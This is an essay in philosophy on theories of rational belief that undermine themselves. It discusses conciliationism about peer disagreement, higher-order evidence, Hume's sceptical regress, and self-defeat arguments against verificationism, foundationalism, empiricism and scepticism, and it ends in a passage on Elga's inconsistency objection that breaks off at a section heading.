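# Self-undermining theories of rational belief

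## What it means for a theory of rational belief to undermine itself

A theory of rational belief is a general account of what people ought to believe, and how confidently, given their evidence. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, intend such theories to cover beliefs on every subject, including beliefs about which theory of rational belief is correct. A theory of this kind therefore applies to itself, and some theories imply that a rational person should, in certain situations, doubt them. Critics call these theories self-undermining or self-defeating and take that implication as grounds for rejecting them, while defenders think it is at worst an inconvenience.

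*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) introduces the problem with the case of a philosopher who has worked through the arguments about internalism (roughly, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the believer's mind) and finds it very likely true. Colleagues she respects reject internalism, though they know the same arguments and are as good at philosophy as she is. She thinks that this sort of disagreement should lower one's confidence, so she becomes much less sure of internalism. But some colleagues she respects also reject her view about disagreement, because they think one may often keep one's opinion when able people dissent. If she treats this dispute like the first, as her theory requires, she has to become much less sure that disagreement should lower confidence, and so can no longer be confident of the theory itself.

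### The restaurant, the pilot and the doctor

Her theory has considerable support, and the standard example in its favour comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five people split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20 per cent tip. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, the other that it is $45. They have done this at many dinners, and when their answers differed, they have been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and neither felt surer of this sum than usual.

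Christensen thinks it obvious that both diners should lose confidence in their own figure. He also thinks, though he finds this a little less obvious, that they should end up giving the two figures about the same credence, or degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A diner who started with a credence of .9 in $43 should therefore end up a bit below .5, since they might both have got the sum wrong.

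The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally likely to judge the question correctly. Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with peers requires a significant loss of confidence. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* states the view in terms of credences. Someone with credence c1 who learns that a peer has credence c2 should, other things being equal, move to a credence significantly closer to c2. The strong form of conciliationism, the equal weight view, gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. The opposing steadfast view allows people to keep their original credence, at least in many cases. One version of it, the right-reasons view, allows this only for whoever judged the original evidence correctly.

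According to conciliationism, even the diner who added correctly should lose confidence in her answer, because she has no independent way of telling that her friend made the mistake.

Disagreement is only one source of this kind of evidence. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that people go wrong either because their information is incomplete or because they mishandle it. First-order evidence bears directly on the question at issue, as the figures on the bill do. Higher-order evidence bears on how reliably or rationally someone has judged that question. The debate about higher-order evidence grew out of the debate about peer disagreement, but its standard example involves only one person.

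In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, that person is a pilot, Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to degree .99. She does the calculation and concludes, correctly, that the fuel will last. Then she sees from her altitude that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time.

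Aisha would be reckless to head out over the Pacific as confident as before, even though her altitude reading has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. A friend on the ground with the same gauge readings would have no reason to change his mind. But Aisha has to wonder whether her gauge readings ever supported her conclusion at all. By contrast, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red can still think that she responded sensibly to how the wall looked.

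The doctor's case is more ordinary. She has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism (a blocked blood vessel) when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She ought to feel some pressure to lower her confidence and recheck her work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* takes this example from an earlier paper of Christensen's. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen describes a similar doctor who is also under the influence of judgment-distorting drugs and emotionally involved with the patient, and many sober clinicians have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same tests. He holds that it would be irrational for her to stay as confident as before, even if her original reasoning was sound.

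### Modest theories

Anyone who accepts these verdicts will find it hard to avoid a further step. Suppose Aisha is an epistemologist as well as a pilot, and she spends the flight working out a defence of the principle that people who are probably hypoxic should lose confidence in the conclusions of their complicated reasoning. Her defence is itself complicated reasoning done at the same altitude. The principle therefore requires her to lose confidence in the principle itself, even though no peer has disagreed with her about anything.

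Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, calls a principle "modest" if it entails that people in some circumstances are rationally required to doubt it. Conciliationism is modest by this definition, and so is almost every current rival theory of disagreement, since nearly all of them allow that dissent from many of one's intellectual superiors should reduce one's confidence at least somewhat. Accounts on which fatigue, bias or drugs matter are modest too. In his 2013 paper, Christensen offers a principle called Minimal Humility, which is so weak that few would want to deny it. It holds that if someone has thought about a complex issue for ten minutes, and then learns that many people, most of them smarter, have studied it at length and independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion, she should become less confident. Minimal Humility is itself a claim about a complex issue,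 so someone who accepted it after ten minutes' thought should become less confident in it if she learned that such a group had rejected it.

Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, lists two views of disagreement that are completely safe from undermining themselves: absolute steadfastness, on which nobody's dissent ever matters, and the right-reasons view. Extending either view to higher-order evidence in general has an obvious drawback, since Aisha may then remain almost certain about the fuel and fly on if she did her sum correctly.

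This is the main reason to regard modesty as common sense, and to suspect any argument that modesty is fatal to a theory. Such an argument would rule out Minimal Humility along with the equal weight view. But Christensen concedes in the later paper that noticing how many theories the objection would rule out does not show where the objection goes wrong.

### Four charges

Critics have used "self-defeating" for several different complaints. Matheson (2015), in *Are Conciliatory Views of Disagreement Self-Defeating?*, discusses different versions of the objection separately. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, distinguishes three charges: that a theory is self-undermining, self-censoring or self-negating. Dixon cites a 2014 paper by Jason Decker for the last two terms; Decker calls a self-undermining theory "self-defeating". All three charges differ from the older and simpler charge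 of self-refutation.

A claim refutes itself if believing it guarantees that it is false. Fleisher's example is "No one has any beliefs". Anyone who believes this has at least one belief, so the claim is false whenever somebody believes it. Conciliationism does not refute itself, because a philosopher can believe it while it is true, even if she should not.

A claim is self-undermining, on Dixon's definition, if it applies to itself and defeats one's justification for believing it. For conciliationism the argument is short:

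1. If people who recognise one another as peers find that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it.
2. Philosophers who recognise one another as peers find that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

Premise 1 is a version of conciliationism about belief and suspension of belief. Premise 2 is a claim about the philosophical profession. A few philosophers would deny it because people can seldom tell who their peers are, but most who write about the problem grant it.

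Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, argues against Dixon that when we consider credences instead of outright belief, the result depends on how opinion is distributed. Suppose ten philosophers have opinions about the simplest form of the equal weight view, on which peers should average their credences. If five have a credence of .9 in the view and five have .1, everyone should move to .5, which is too low for belief. If eight have .9 and two have .1, the average is .74, and a supporter might still count as believing the theory despite real dissent. Justin shows that disagreement about conciliationism need not by itself stop people from rationally believing it, though he does not show that opinion is in fact so favourable.

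A theory is self-censoring if it implies that people should not follow it. Suppose that a philosopher who follows conciliationism should, after meeting her critics, have a credence of .4 in conciliationism and .6 in the steadfast view. Suppose also that people should follow whichever theory they find more probable. Then she should stop conciliating, both in philosophy and elsewhere. If she and a friend disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill, for example, she should stick to her own figure. The philosopher Adam Elga based the best-known argument against conciliationism on this idea. He claims that the view ends up requiring incompatible responses to the same evidence.

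The argument relies heavily on the second supposition, which is not part of conciliationism. As Christensen points out, the philosopher could fully obey conciliationism by lowering her credence in it and continuing to conciliate about everything else, though she would then hold opinions she suspects are irrational (a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia). Littlejohn (2020), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, doubts that conciliatory views call for their own rejection, and doubts that this would show them to be incoherent even if they did.

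The most severe of the three charges is that a theory is self-negating, which means it commits anyone who holds it to believing that it is not true. A theory that leaves its holder with a credence of .5 in it is not self-negating, since .5 is no more disbelief than belief. But suppose a conciliationist has a credence of .95 in her theory and nineteen peers each have a credence of .05. Averaging takes her credence to .095, so she should be about 90 per cent confident that her theory is false. According to Dixon, proponents of the charge in the literature reach the same conclusion through repeated disagreements, which either push the credence down to zero or never let it settle.

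### True but not rationally believable

The charge of self-undermining has the most straightforward basis of these charges. Dixon, who presses it harder than anyone, grants that it does not show conciliationism to be false. That can sound like a contradiction, because one might expect a correct theory of rational belief to be rational to believe.

A theory of rational belief, like any other claim, can be true even when it is not rational to believe it. Suppose a treasurer is honest, but a thief has forged the accounts so well that any competent auditor would conclude she stole the money. The treasurer is innocent, but the auditor cannot rationally believe it. This is not a paradox, because her innocence depends on what she did, while what the auditor can rationally believe depends on his evidence. If conciliationism is true, a philosopher half of whose peers reject it is in the auditor's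 position. Their dissent is misleading evidence, and conciliationism requires people to respect misleading evidence when they have no independent way to recognise it as misleading. Christensen does not find this mysterious, though he thinks there are harder problems closely related to it.

"Conciliationism is true, but I cannot rationally believe it" is an odd thing to say. It is usually compared to Moore's paradox, named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is" could easily be true, and someone else could sensibly say the same of the speaker, but the speaker herself cannot sensibly assert it. Dixon thinks this problem is what damages conciliationism. On most accounts of assertion, people should not assert what it would be irrational for them to believe, so the conciliationist seems unable to assert her own view. Nor can she claim that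 the restaurant case adequately justifies it, however compelling the case looks.

These are real problems for the person defending conciliationism, but they are less specific to it than they seem. If conciliationism is true, the internalist in the opening example faces the same problems, and so do the defenders of most views on which able philosophers are evenly split. The conciliationist differs from them in that she cannot object to the rule that creates the problems, since it is the rule she defends.

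The comparison with Moore's paradox also fails in an important respect, as both Dixon and Fleisher observe. Nobody could rationally believe the sentence about the rain in any situation. Likewise, if the claim that no belief is ever justified is true, nobody is justified in believing it, regardless of who agrees with it. Conciliationism is in trouble only because of who happens to reject it. If its critics came to accept it for good reasons, its supporters could believe it without violating it.

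Dixon finds little comfort in this, because philosophers rarely settle large questions. He cites surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which professional philosophers divide fairly evenly between incompatible views on many of the central problems. He concludes that conciliationism is "almost certainly" self-undermining for good. He may well be right, but a permanent problem can still be a contingent one, and its permanence does not bear on whether conciliationism is true. There is a fact about how many people were standing on a certain beach at noon on some day in the year 1300, even though nobody will ever have the evidence to believe the right number.

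However, the hope of future agreement does not answer the charge of inconsistency, because that charge, as Christensen notes, does not depend on what anyone currently thinks. A theory is defective now if it requires incompatible responses to the same evidence in even one possible situation. Similarly, a traffic code that required drivers both to stop and to keep moving when a signal failed would be defective even in a town whose signals had never failed.

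So the critic needs a further premise to show that a modest theory is false, and not merely that its supporters are badly placed to believe it. The premise might be that a correct theory must be one that people can rationally believe, or that people must never follow a theory they doubt. Is any such premise true, and if so, does any of these charges count against a theory's truth?

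## Standards of justification that fail their own test

The premise that a correct theory must be rational to believe by its own standards is much older than the debate about disagreement. Philosophers have relied on it, openly or not, in arguments against theories of meaning, evidence and justification, and against scepticism. They almost always take a standard proposed for beliefs in general and check whether belief in the standard itself meets it. Some of these arguments seriously weaken their targets, but conciliationism resembles fewer of those targets than one might expect.

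### Hume's regress

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), starts from a piece of modesty that sounds like common sense. Even expert mathematicians make mistakes, so after any piece of reasoning we should consider how often we have gone wrong before and adjust our confidence. Merchants already do something like this when they lay out their accounts so as to catch the errors of a skilled accountant. Hume then applies the adjustment to itself:

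1. Whenever we make a judgment, we ought to correct our confidence in it for the chance that we judged badly.
2. The correction is another judgment, this time about our own faculties, so we ought to correct it too, and so on without end.
3. Each correction lowers our confidence in the original judgment.
4. Anything that goes on shrinking without end shrinks to nothing.
5. So we ought to end up with no confidence in anything.

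Suppose a bookkeeper has added up a long column, and each correction multiplies her confidence in the total by .9. Her confidence falls to .9, then .81, then .729. It is about .35 after ten corrections, .12 after twenty, and .005 after fifty.

Premise 4 is false as it stands, because repeated corrections can keep lowering a reasoner's confidence without bringing it to zero. If she multiplies it by .9, then by .99, then by .999 and so on, it never drops below .89. Charles Peirce and W. V. Quine both noticed this. But it is a special case, since she has to be surer of each estimate than of the one before, and Hume gives no sign of granting that.

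Premise 3 has a worse problem. Multiplying by .9 every time means assuming that if the bookkeeper has misjudged her reliability, her total must be wrong. But a bookkeeper who is less reliable than she thinks still gets many sums right. Suppose the total has a .9 chance of being right if her estimate of her reliability is sound, and a .5 chance if it is not, and she is .9 confident that the estimate is sound. Her credence in the total should then be (.9 × .9) + (.1 × .5) = .86, not .81. If she goes on to doubt the estimate in the same way, with the same two chances at every stage, her credence falls to .844, then to .838, and levels off at about .833.

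A correction also doesn't have to lower her confidence. If her estimate is off, her true rate of success may be as likely to be .95 as .85, in which case the second correction leaves her confidence at exactly .9.

It is also odd for the argument to end in a credence of 0 in the total. That would be certainty that the total is wrong, and nobody can discover a mistake just by worrying long enough about her competence. Hume wanted the argument to end in suspended judgment. The Hume scholar David Owen uses this point against readings on which Hume is simply multiplying fractions. In *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Owen also recalls how harshly earlier readers judged the argument, which David Stove ranked among the worst ever to take in a man of genius.

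Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises what he considers a more fundamental objection, that reason does not oblige us to keep iterating. This seems right. If the bookkeeper has checked a thousand old columns and found that she got nine hundred right, her figure of .9 already reflects all the ways she goes wrong. She should adjust it if she has a particular reason to think those columns were unusually easy, but the bare possibility of another round of doubt is no reason to adjust it.

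Hume could find no error in his argument, but he went on believing things anyway, as he thought everybody would. He suggests that after the first correction or two, the mind is straining, its ideas are faint, and the reasoning no longer has much influence on what we believe. He concludes that belief belongs more to the feeling part of our nature than to the thinking part. If the arithmetic above is right, he did not need that conclusion to save belief from reason, because a rule requiring fallible people to allow for their fallibility can apply to its own applications without destroying all their beliefs.

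### Standards that leave themselves out

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna, wanted a test that would separate science from metaphysics. Their verification principle makes a sentence meaningful, in the sense of stating something true or false, only if it is analytic (true or false because of what its words mean) or some possible observation would bear on it. Critics soon turned the test around:

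1. A sentence is meaningful only if it is analytic or some possible observation would bear on it.
2. Sentence 1 is not analytic, and no possible observation bears on it.
3. So if sentence 1 is true, it is meaningless, and therefore not true.

The objection that the verification principle fails its own test is more damaging than most arguments of this kind, because the principle is a standard of meaning. If it fails, it is meaningless and so cannot be true. A standard of justification that fails its own test can still be true, even if nobody has any justification for believing it.

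In the introduction he added to *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1946, A. J. Ayer replied that the verification principle is a definition, though not an arbitrary one. Rudolf Carnap came to treat such criteria as proposals about what sort of language science should use. Either way, premise 2 fails or no longer matters, since neither a definition nor a proposal needs support from observations. But a metaphysician can reject a proposal, and if the positivists have defined "meaningful" for their own purposes, she may not mind that her sentences don't meet their definition.

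Alvin Plantinga's target, in *Reason and Belief in God* (1983), was a standard of justification. Classical foundationalists think that rational beliefs form a structure in which some are basic and the rest derive their support from those. They admit only three kinds of basic belief: the self-evident, such as simple arithmetic; the incorrigible, such as the belief that one seems to see something red, about which one supposedly cannot be mistaken; and whatever is evident to the senses. Plantinga thought that people who dismissed belief in God for lack of evidence were relying on this standard, and he argued that it disqualifies itself:

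1. On the classical standard, a belief is rational only if it is self-evident, incorrigible or evident to the senses, or derives its support from beliefs that are.
2. The classical standard is not self-evident, incorrigible or evident to the senses.
3. Nobody has shown how to derive it from beliefs that are.
4. So people who accept the standard violate it.

Premise 3 is the most open to attack. Plantinga himself recommends finding out which beliefs may properly be basic by collecting clear examples and generalising from them. Philip Quinn replied in 1985 that a classical foundationalist could use the same procedure and arrive at the classical standard. She would still have to show that her verdicts about the examples meet that standard, for instance by being self-evident, and it is not obvious that she could. No one has met Plantinga's challenge to general satisfaction, but he has not proved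 that no one could. If he is right, it follows only that people should not accept classical foundationalism, which could still be true.

George Bealer's *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992) takes on a view associated with Quine, on which natural science sets the limits of what we may justifiably believe:

1. A person's evidence consists only of her experiences or observations.
2. A theory is justified for her only if it belongs to the simplest comprehensive theory that explains her evidence.
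3. That theory is natural science, together with the logic and mathematics it needs.
4. Claims 1 to 3 are about evidence and justification, and natural science contains no claims about these.
5. So, if claims 1 to 3 are true, nobody is justified in believing them.

Bealer's remedy is to count intuitions as evidence alongside observations. An empiricist who does not want to do that will probably deny claim 4. Quine hoped to make epistemology a chapter of psychology, and if someone could define "justified" in scientific terms, the empiricist's principles might find a place within science. But it is hard to say what would make such a definition correct, because philosophers normally test definitions of "justified" against their intuitions about cases, and claim 1 excludes those from the evidence. In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), Bas van Fraassen instead treats empiricism as a stance, a set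 of attitudes and commitments towards inquiry, rather than a thesis. This is close to Carnap's response to the earlier problem and has much the same drawback, which is that a rationalist who does not share the stance has not made a mistake about any fact.

All three arguments depend mainly on the word "only." Someone who believes that observation justifies beliefs, but not that only observation does, can consistently accept that observation does not support her view, since she may have some other justification for it.

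### Relying on how things seem

Michael Huemer has tried to get a positive result out of self-defeat. He defends phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems to a person to be so, and she has no reason to doubt it, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. As Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, notes, Huemer intends this to cover memory, introspection and intuition as well as the senses. Huemer's argument of 2007 goes roughly as follows:

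1. Leaving aside wishful thinking and the like, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if its basis is something that confers justification.
3. So if appearances confer no justification, none of these beliefs is justified, and that includes the belief that appearances confer no justification.

A philosopher who accepts an argument against trusting appearances presumably does so because the premises seem true to her and the conclusion seems to follow.

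In a 2011 reply, John DePoe denies premise 1. Someone might believe that she is in pain because she is directly aware of the pain, not because it seems to her that she is in pain. If some beliefs have this basis, an opponent of Huemer's may have a basis for her view other than how things seem to her, provided that her philosophical beliefs can also rest on direct awareness. It is hard to see how to settle whether beliefs do rest on direct awareness, because when a person is directly aware of something, it generally also seems to her to be so, and introspection may not show which of the two her belief rests on.

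The argument has a gap even if premise 1 is true. Huemer's principle is about all appearances, but the argument only counts against people who think that no appearances justify anything. Someone who rejects phenomenal conservatism might hold that appearances justify beliefs only when they come from a reliable faculty. She can consistently rely on appearances to argue for this as long as she thinks those appearances come from a reliable faculty, so the argument does not show that her view is self-defeating.

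### Arguing with the sceptic

A sceptic who argues that arguments never justify anything seems even more open to the charge of self-refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* recounts how critics accused the ancient sceptics of refuting or contradicting themselves, even though the sceptics tried to describe what they did without laying down doctrines. Sextus Empiricus, whose books are the main source for the Pyrrhonian school, compared sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they flush out. Scholars disagree about whether he is admitting that the arguments refute themselves (Mark McPherran thinks so, and Luca Castagnoli does not). But the comparison shows why the charge need not worry him. The Pyrrhonist wants to suspend judgment. If her argument removes her opponent's confidence and then itself, she has achieved that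 aim and has no doctrine left to defend.

Some modern sceptics about philosophy have a similar defence, which Liu (2025), in *Meta-philosophical Skepticism, Self-defeat and Pragmatic Justification*, calls "parasitic". The sceptic does not have to believe her premises as long as her audience does. Liu objects that once the audience sees that the premises undermine themselves, it should drop them. This may be right, but the audience then has to give up something it found plausible, and the sceptic has still not asserted anything.

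Hume also rejected a quick dismissal of scepticism, which holds that if sceptical reasoning is strong, reason must have some authority, and if it is weak, it cannot overturn what we believe. He answered that sceptical reasoning would be strong and weak by turns. Because it gets all its force from reason, it weakens itself as it weakens reason, until neither has any force left. The sceptical argument would therefore destroy itself only after destroying all our other beliefs.

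Rinard (2019), in *Reasoning one's way out of skepticism*, tries to show that a sceptic can argue herself back to believing in ordinary knowledge, using only premises that she could accept while still a sceptic:

1. If it is rational to accept scepticism about the external world, it is rational to accept scepticism about the past.
2. If it is rational to accept scepticism about the past, it is rational to accept the argument from there to scepticism about complex reasoning.
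3. It is not rational to accept that argument.
4. So it is not rational to accept scepticism about the external world.

The argument for premise 1 is that the same reasoning supports both scepticisms. A brain in a vat could have exactly the experiences you are having, so, the sceptic argues, your experiences do not favour the ordinary world over the vat. Now suppose the brain's makers run it for only one minute and give it a lifetime of false memories. By the same reasoning, your apparent memories do not favour an ordinary past over being such a brain.

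Rinard defines complex reasoning as reasoning with more steps than a person can hold in mind at once. Someone who reaches the conclusion of a long proof has only an apparent memory of working through the beginning. Rinard imagines Candace, who finishes such a proof and then learns that she has taken a drug that produces false memories. Candace should suspend judgment about the theorem, even if her proof was good. Scepticism about the past puts everyone in Candace's position for every long argument, which gives us premise 2.

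Scepticism about complex reasoning holds that complex reasoning justifies nothing, but the argument for it is itself long. Someone who accepts this view can tell that she has no short argument for it in mind, and that it is too surprising to be believed without one. So she believes the view while also believing that it is irrational for her to believe it, a state called epistemic akrasia. Rinard illustrates this state with Randall, who concludes that on his evidence he should not expect the stock market to return 8 per cent a year, but expects it anyway and invests all his savings. Rinard thinks that no rational person is in this state, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether it is always irrational.

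Suspending judgment does not help the sceptic either, according to Rinard. Someone who suspends judgment about the external world should also suspend judgment about complex reasoning, but complex reasoning persuaded her to suspend judgment. If she becomes unsure whether suspension is rational, she violates a more general principle that a rational person believes each of her attitudes is rational. She also no longer trusts her memory of why she suspended judgment, so when she next sees her hand and feels inclined to believe in it, she has no reason to resist. Rinard adds that rationality cannot forbid belief, disbelief and suspension all at once, which leaves disbelief in scepticism.

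Rinard admits that she has not identified a false premise in the sceptic's original argument. Janvid objects in *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) that the argument is therefore as threatening as before. Janvid also distinguishes rationality from justification. If the two differ, scepticism might be irrational to believe even though nobody has any justification for ordinary beliefs. Janvid also thinks that if Rinard has found something self-undermining in scepticism, a Pyrrhonist can use it.

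Satta gives the sceptic three further replies. Many sceptics deny only that we know things about the external world, and allow that we have some justification for believing them. These sceptics can go on trusting their memories, so they are not led to scepticism about complex reasoning. Other sceptics may care more about having accurate beliefs than about being rational. They can ask why obeying Rinard's principles would make their beliefs more accurate, which she does not explain. Satta also thinks that suspension of judgment may be the default attitude, the one to take when there is no good reason for any other. It would then not need the endorsement that Rinard demands.

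I think Janvid and Satta are right that the sceptic's case still stands, and an objection Rinard discusses helps to show why.

Someone just like us, except that she could hold the whole sceptical argument in mind at once, would not find it complex and could accept it without undermining herself. Rinard replies that we need not defer to this person, because we would undermine ourselves by adopting her belief. That may be right about what we should believe, but the truth of the sceptic's premises cannot depend on how many steps a person can keep in her head. Even if every step of Rinard's argument is sound, it is about the position of people who believe scepticism and leaves open whether scepticism is true.

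### Arguments from moral disagreement

Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, uses self-application to defend moral realism, by which he means the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes and that we are justified in believing some of them. Opponents often argue against it from the fact that excellent moral philosophers disagree. Sampson examines four such arguments and finds in each a premise that is as controversial as the moral claims under attack. One of them relies on conciliationism, whose troubles with its own critics are by now familiar. Another comes from Justin Horn:

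1. If there is widespread moral disagreement that would survive full information and faultless reasoning, then many people would have many false moral beliefs even if they used our best method of moral inquiry flawlessly.
2. In that case the method is unreliable for many people.
3. Someone who knows this is not justified in trusting the method, unless she has a special reason to think it reliable in her own case.
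4. None of us has such a reason.
5. So if we become aware of disagreement of this kind, we are not justified in our moral beliefs.

The method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases to one another until they fit. Epistemologists use it too, and they have disagreed for decades about what justifies a belief, though neither side appears to lack information or make logical errors. So if Horn's argument removes our justification for moral beliefs, it also removes our justification for premises 3 and 4, which are claims in epistemology. Sampson concludes that nobody should accept Horn's conclusion because of this argument, whether or not it is sound.

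Moral philosophers have failed to agree on foundations for over two thousand years, and Brian Leiter, drawing on Nietzsche, thinks the best explanation is that there are no moral facts. When critics point out that metaphysics and epistemology are just as deadlocked, he is willing to deny that there are facts in those fields too. But the claim that a lack of facts best explains long deadlock is itself a claim in metaphysics or epistemology, so on Leiter's view there is no fact about whether it is correct.

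Richard Rowland's argument faces a similar difficulty. Rowland holds that a moral truth must be one that some possible person could discover, and that ideally rational and informed people who disagreed about a moral question would have to suspend judgment. On this view, if such people would disagree about the death penalty, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Sampson replies that they would probably also disagree about whether they had to suspend judgment, so by the same reasoning there would be no fact about that either.

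Sampson thinks realists should not worry about any of the existing arguments. He has a strong case against Leiter and Rowland, but Horn's argument should worry realists more than he allows. A realist who accepts Sampson's point and becomes unsure of premise 3, with a credence of about .5, should then be unsure whether her moral beliefs are justified, which is a doubt she wanted to avoid. Liu discusses a similar proposal by Nathan Ballantyne that a sceptical principle may require some doubt about itself without requiring its own rejection. Liu objects that the principle would then only slightly damage other philosophical claims. But the damage depends on how well supported those claims were to begin with, and a strongly supported principle could remain credible after a loss of confidence that would discredit a weaker claim.

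### Lacking support and requiring doubt

In these arguments, "self-defeat" refers to two different defects. One is that a standard does not license belief in itself, because it lacks the kind of support it requires. If Plantinga and Bealer are right, classical foundationalism and Quine's sort of empiricism have this defect. It does not depend on anyone learning that she is tired or drugged, or that her colleagues disagree with her. The other defect is that a standard requires people with certain evidence to doubt the standard itself. Hume's rule about correcting judgments, conciliationism and Minimal Humility can all do this.

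A theory can call for doubt about itself without failing its own standard of justification, and vice versa. Conciliationism calls for doubt about itself only because of who rejects it. It does not require that a person's original justification come only from certain sources, so Plantinga's and Bealer's arguments do not apply to it.

It is also unclear how much it matters if a standard of justification lacks support. Larry Sanger, in a dissertation published on the site Find Enlightenment, suggests that Sextus assumed a person is justified in a belief only if she is aware of what justifies it. Sanger agrees with the epistemologist William Alston that little supports this assumption. A child who sees a dog can be justified in believing that a dog is in front of her, though she has never considered any standard of justification, let alone defended one. Sanger does think it would be bad for epistemologists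 if no standard could be justified, since they would lose a good reason for arguing about standards.

Conciliationists cannot use the replies that helped Ayer and van Fraassen, because they think that a diner who ignores her friend's answer is making a mistake, and they could not maintain this if their theory were just a proposal that the diner may decline. Elga also charges that conciliationism gives two conflicting answers about what to believe, whereas a classical foundationalist who cannot support her standard still gets one answer from it about any other belief.

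## The argument that a self-doubting theory gives inconsistent advice

Elga's charge of inconsistency developed from an older puzzle about how to choose a rule for learning from evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis defines an inductive method as a systematic way of basing one's degrees of belief on the available evidence. A method takes a hypothesis h and evidence e and returns a number C(h | e) between 0 and 1. Someone trusts the method if her credence in h given e equals that number.

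A method also yields estimates of quantities, such as the speed of a racehorse or the accuracy of inductive methods. People want to use the most accurate method, but they need a method to estimate which one that is. Lewis compares them to shoppers in a world where consumer magazines such as *Consumer Reports* and *Consumer Bulletin* rank one another along with everything else. Shoppers there would already have to know which magazine to read in order to find that out.

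In Lewis's terms, a method recommends whichever method is most accurate by its own estimates, and it is immodest if it recommends itself. Immodesty is easy to achieve. A fortune-teller has an immodest method if she looks into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the word "Yes". But nobody can stably trust a method that lacks immodesty. Suppose a shopper trusts *Consumer Bulletin*, and its new issue rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and *Consumer Bulletin* not acceptable. If she trusts the magazine, she should take its advice, and then she will no longer trust it. Lewis therefore concludes that immodesty is a necessary but not sufficient condition for an adequate method.

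Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty even when it led to an absurd result. Rudolf Carnap had studied a family of methods that predict the next observation by adding a number of imaginary observations, λ, to the real ones and spreading them evenly over the possible outcomes. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, and the first ball drawn is red. With λ = 2, we add one imaginary red ball and one imaginary white one, so the credence that another ball is red should be 2/3. With λ = 0, we add none, so it should be 1. Lewis proved that, on Carnap's way of measuring accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, and that when everything in the sample is of one kind, it is the method with λ = 0. So after a single red ball, the only method that recommends itself makes people certain about the colour of a ball they have not seen. Lewis thought the fault might lie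 in the measure of accuracy or in considering only Carnap's family.

His proof also shows that a method can recommend itself on some evidence but not on other evidence. Conciliationism similarly supports confidence in itself when able philosophers agree with it and doubt when they don't.

### Lightning and a rainbow

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, used Lewis's magazine example to argue that some theories are false. The paper circulated as a preprint before appearing in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010). Elga had recently defended the equal weight view, a conciliatory position, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He credits the objection to an unpublished draft by Thomas Kelly, who discussed it without endorsing it, and he adapts the central step from Hartry Field's "Apriority as an Evaluative Notion" (2000).

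In Elga's version of the analogy, *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which is to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all the advice in *Consumer Reports*, because that would mean buying only X and only Y.

Elga thinks of an inductive method as a rule that assigns a state of belief to every possible course of experience. Two methods compete if they assign incompatible states to some experience that someone might still have. He then imagines two competing methods, M and N:

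1. After lightning followed by a rainbow, M requires belief state X.
2. After lightning followed by a rainbow, N requires belief state Y, and nobody can be in both states.
3. After lightning, M requires people to stop following M and start following N.
4. So after lightning followed by a rainbow, M requires X directly and requires Y by way of N.

A person's view about disagreement is part of her inductive method, because other people's opinions are part of her evidence. If that view calls for its own rejection, so does the method that contains it. Conciliationism seems to call for its own rejection when a friend she respects argues against it, because it requires her to move towards the friend's opinion.

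The conciliationist can reply that her theory only requires her to become unsure whether she or her friend is right, not to convert to her friend's view. Elga answers in a footnote that someone who becomes less sure how to respond to disagreement should change how she responds to the disagreements she meets next. The change will be smaller than a conversion would bring, but it is still a change to a competing method. His section on possible replies reads, in full, "There is no good reply. Conciliatory views stand refuted." He means views that are conciliatory about every subject, and he goes on to defend a conciliatory view that makes an exception for disagreement about disagreement.

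A rule can sometimes defer to another rule without giving inconsistent advice. For example, a hospital's protocol might direct nurses to use the national guideline whenever the hospital's own dosage chart is out of date. The nurses never get two conflicting doses, because the protocol doesn't also require them to follow the outdated chart. Elga's claim covers only fundamental methods, meaning those whose use no further method governs, but even a fundamental method could contain such an exception. M is inconsistent because it still requires X after directing people to N. So we need to know what conciliationism requires of people who have come to doubt it, and whether its original requirements still apply to them.

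### Apollo and Telemachus

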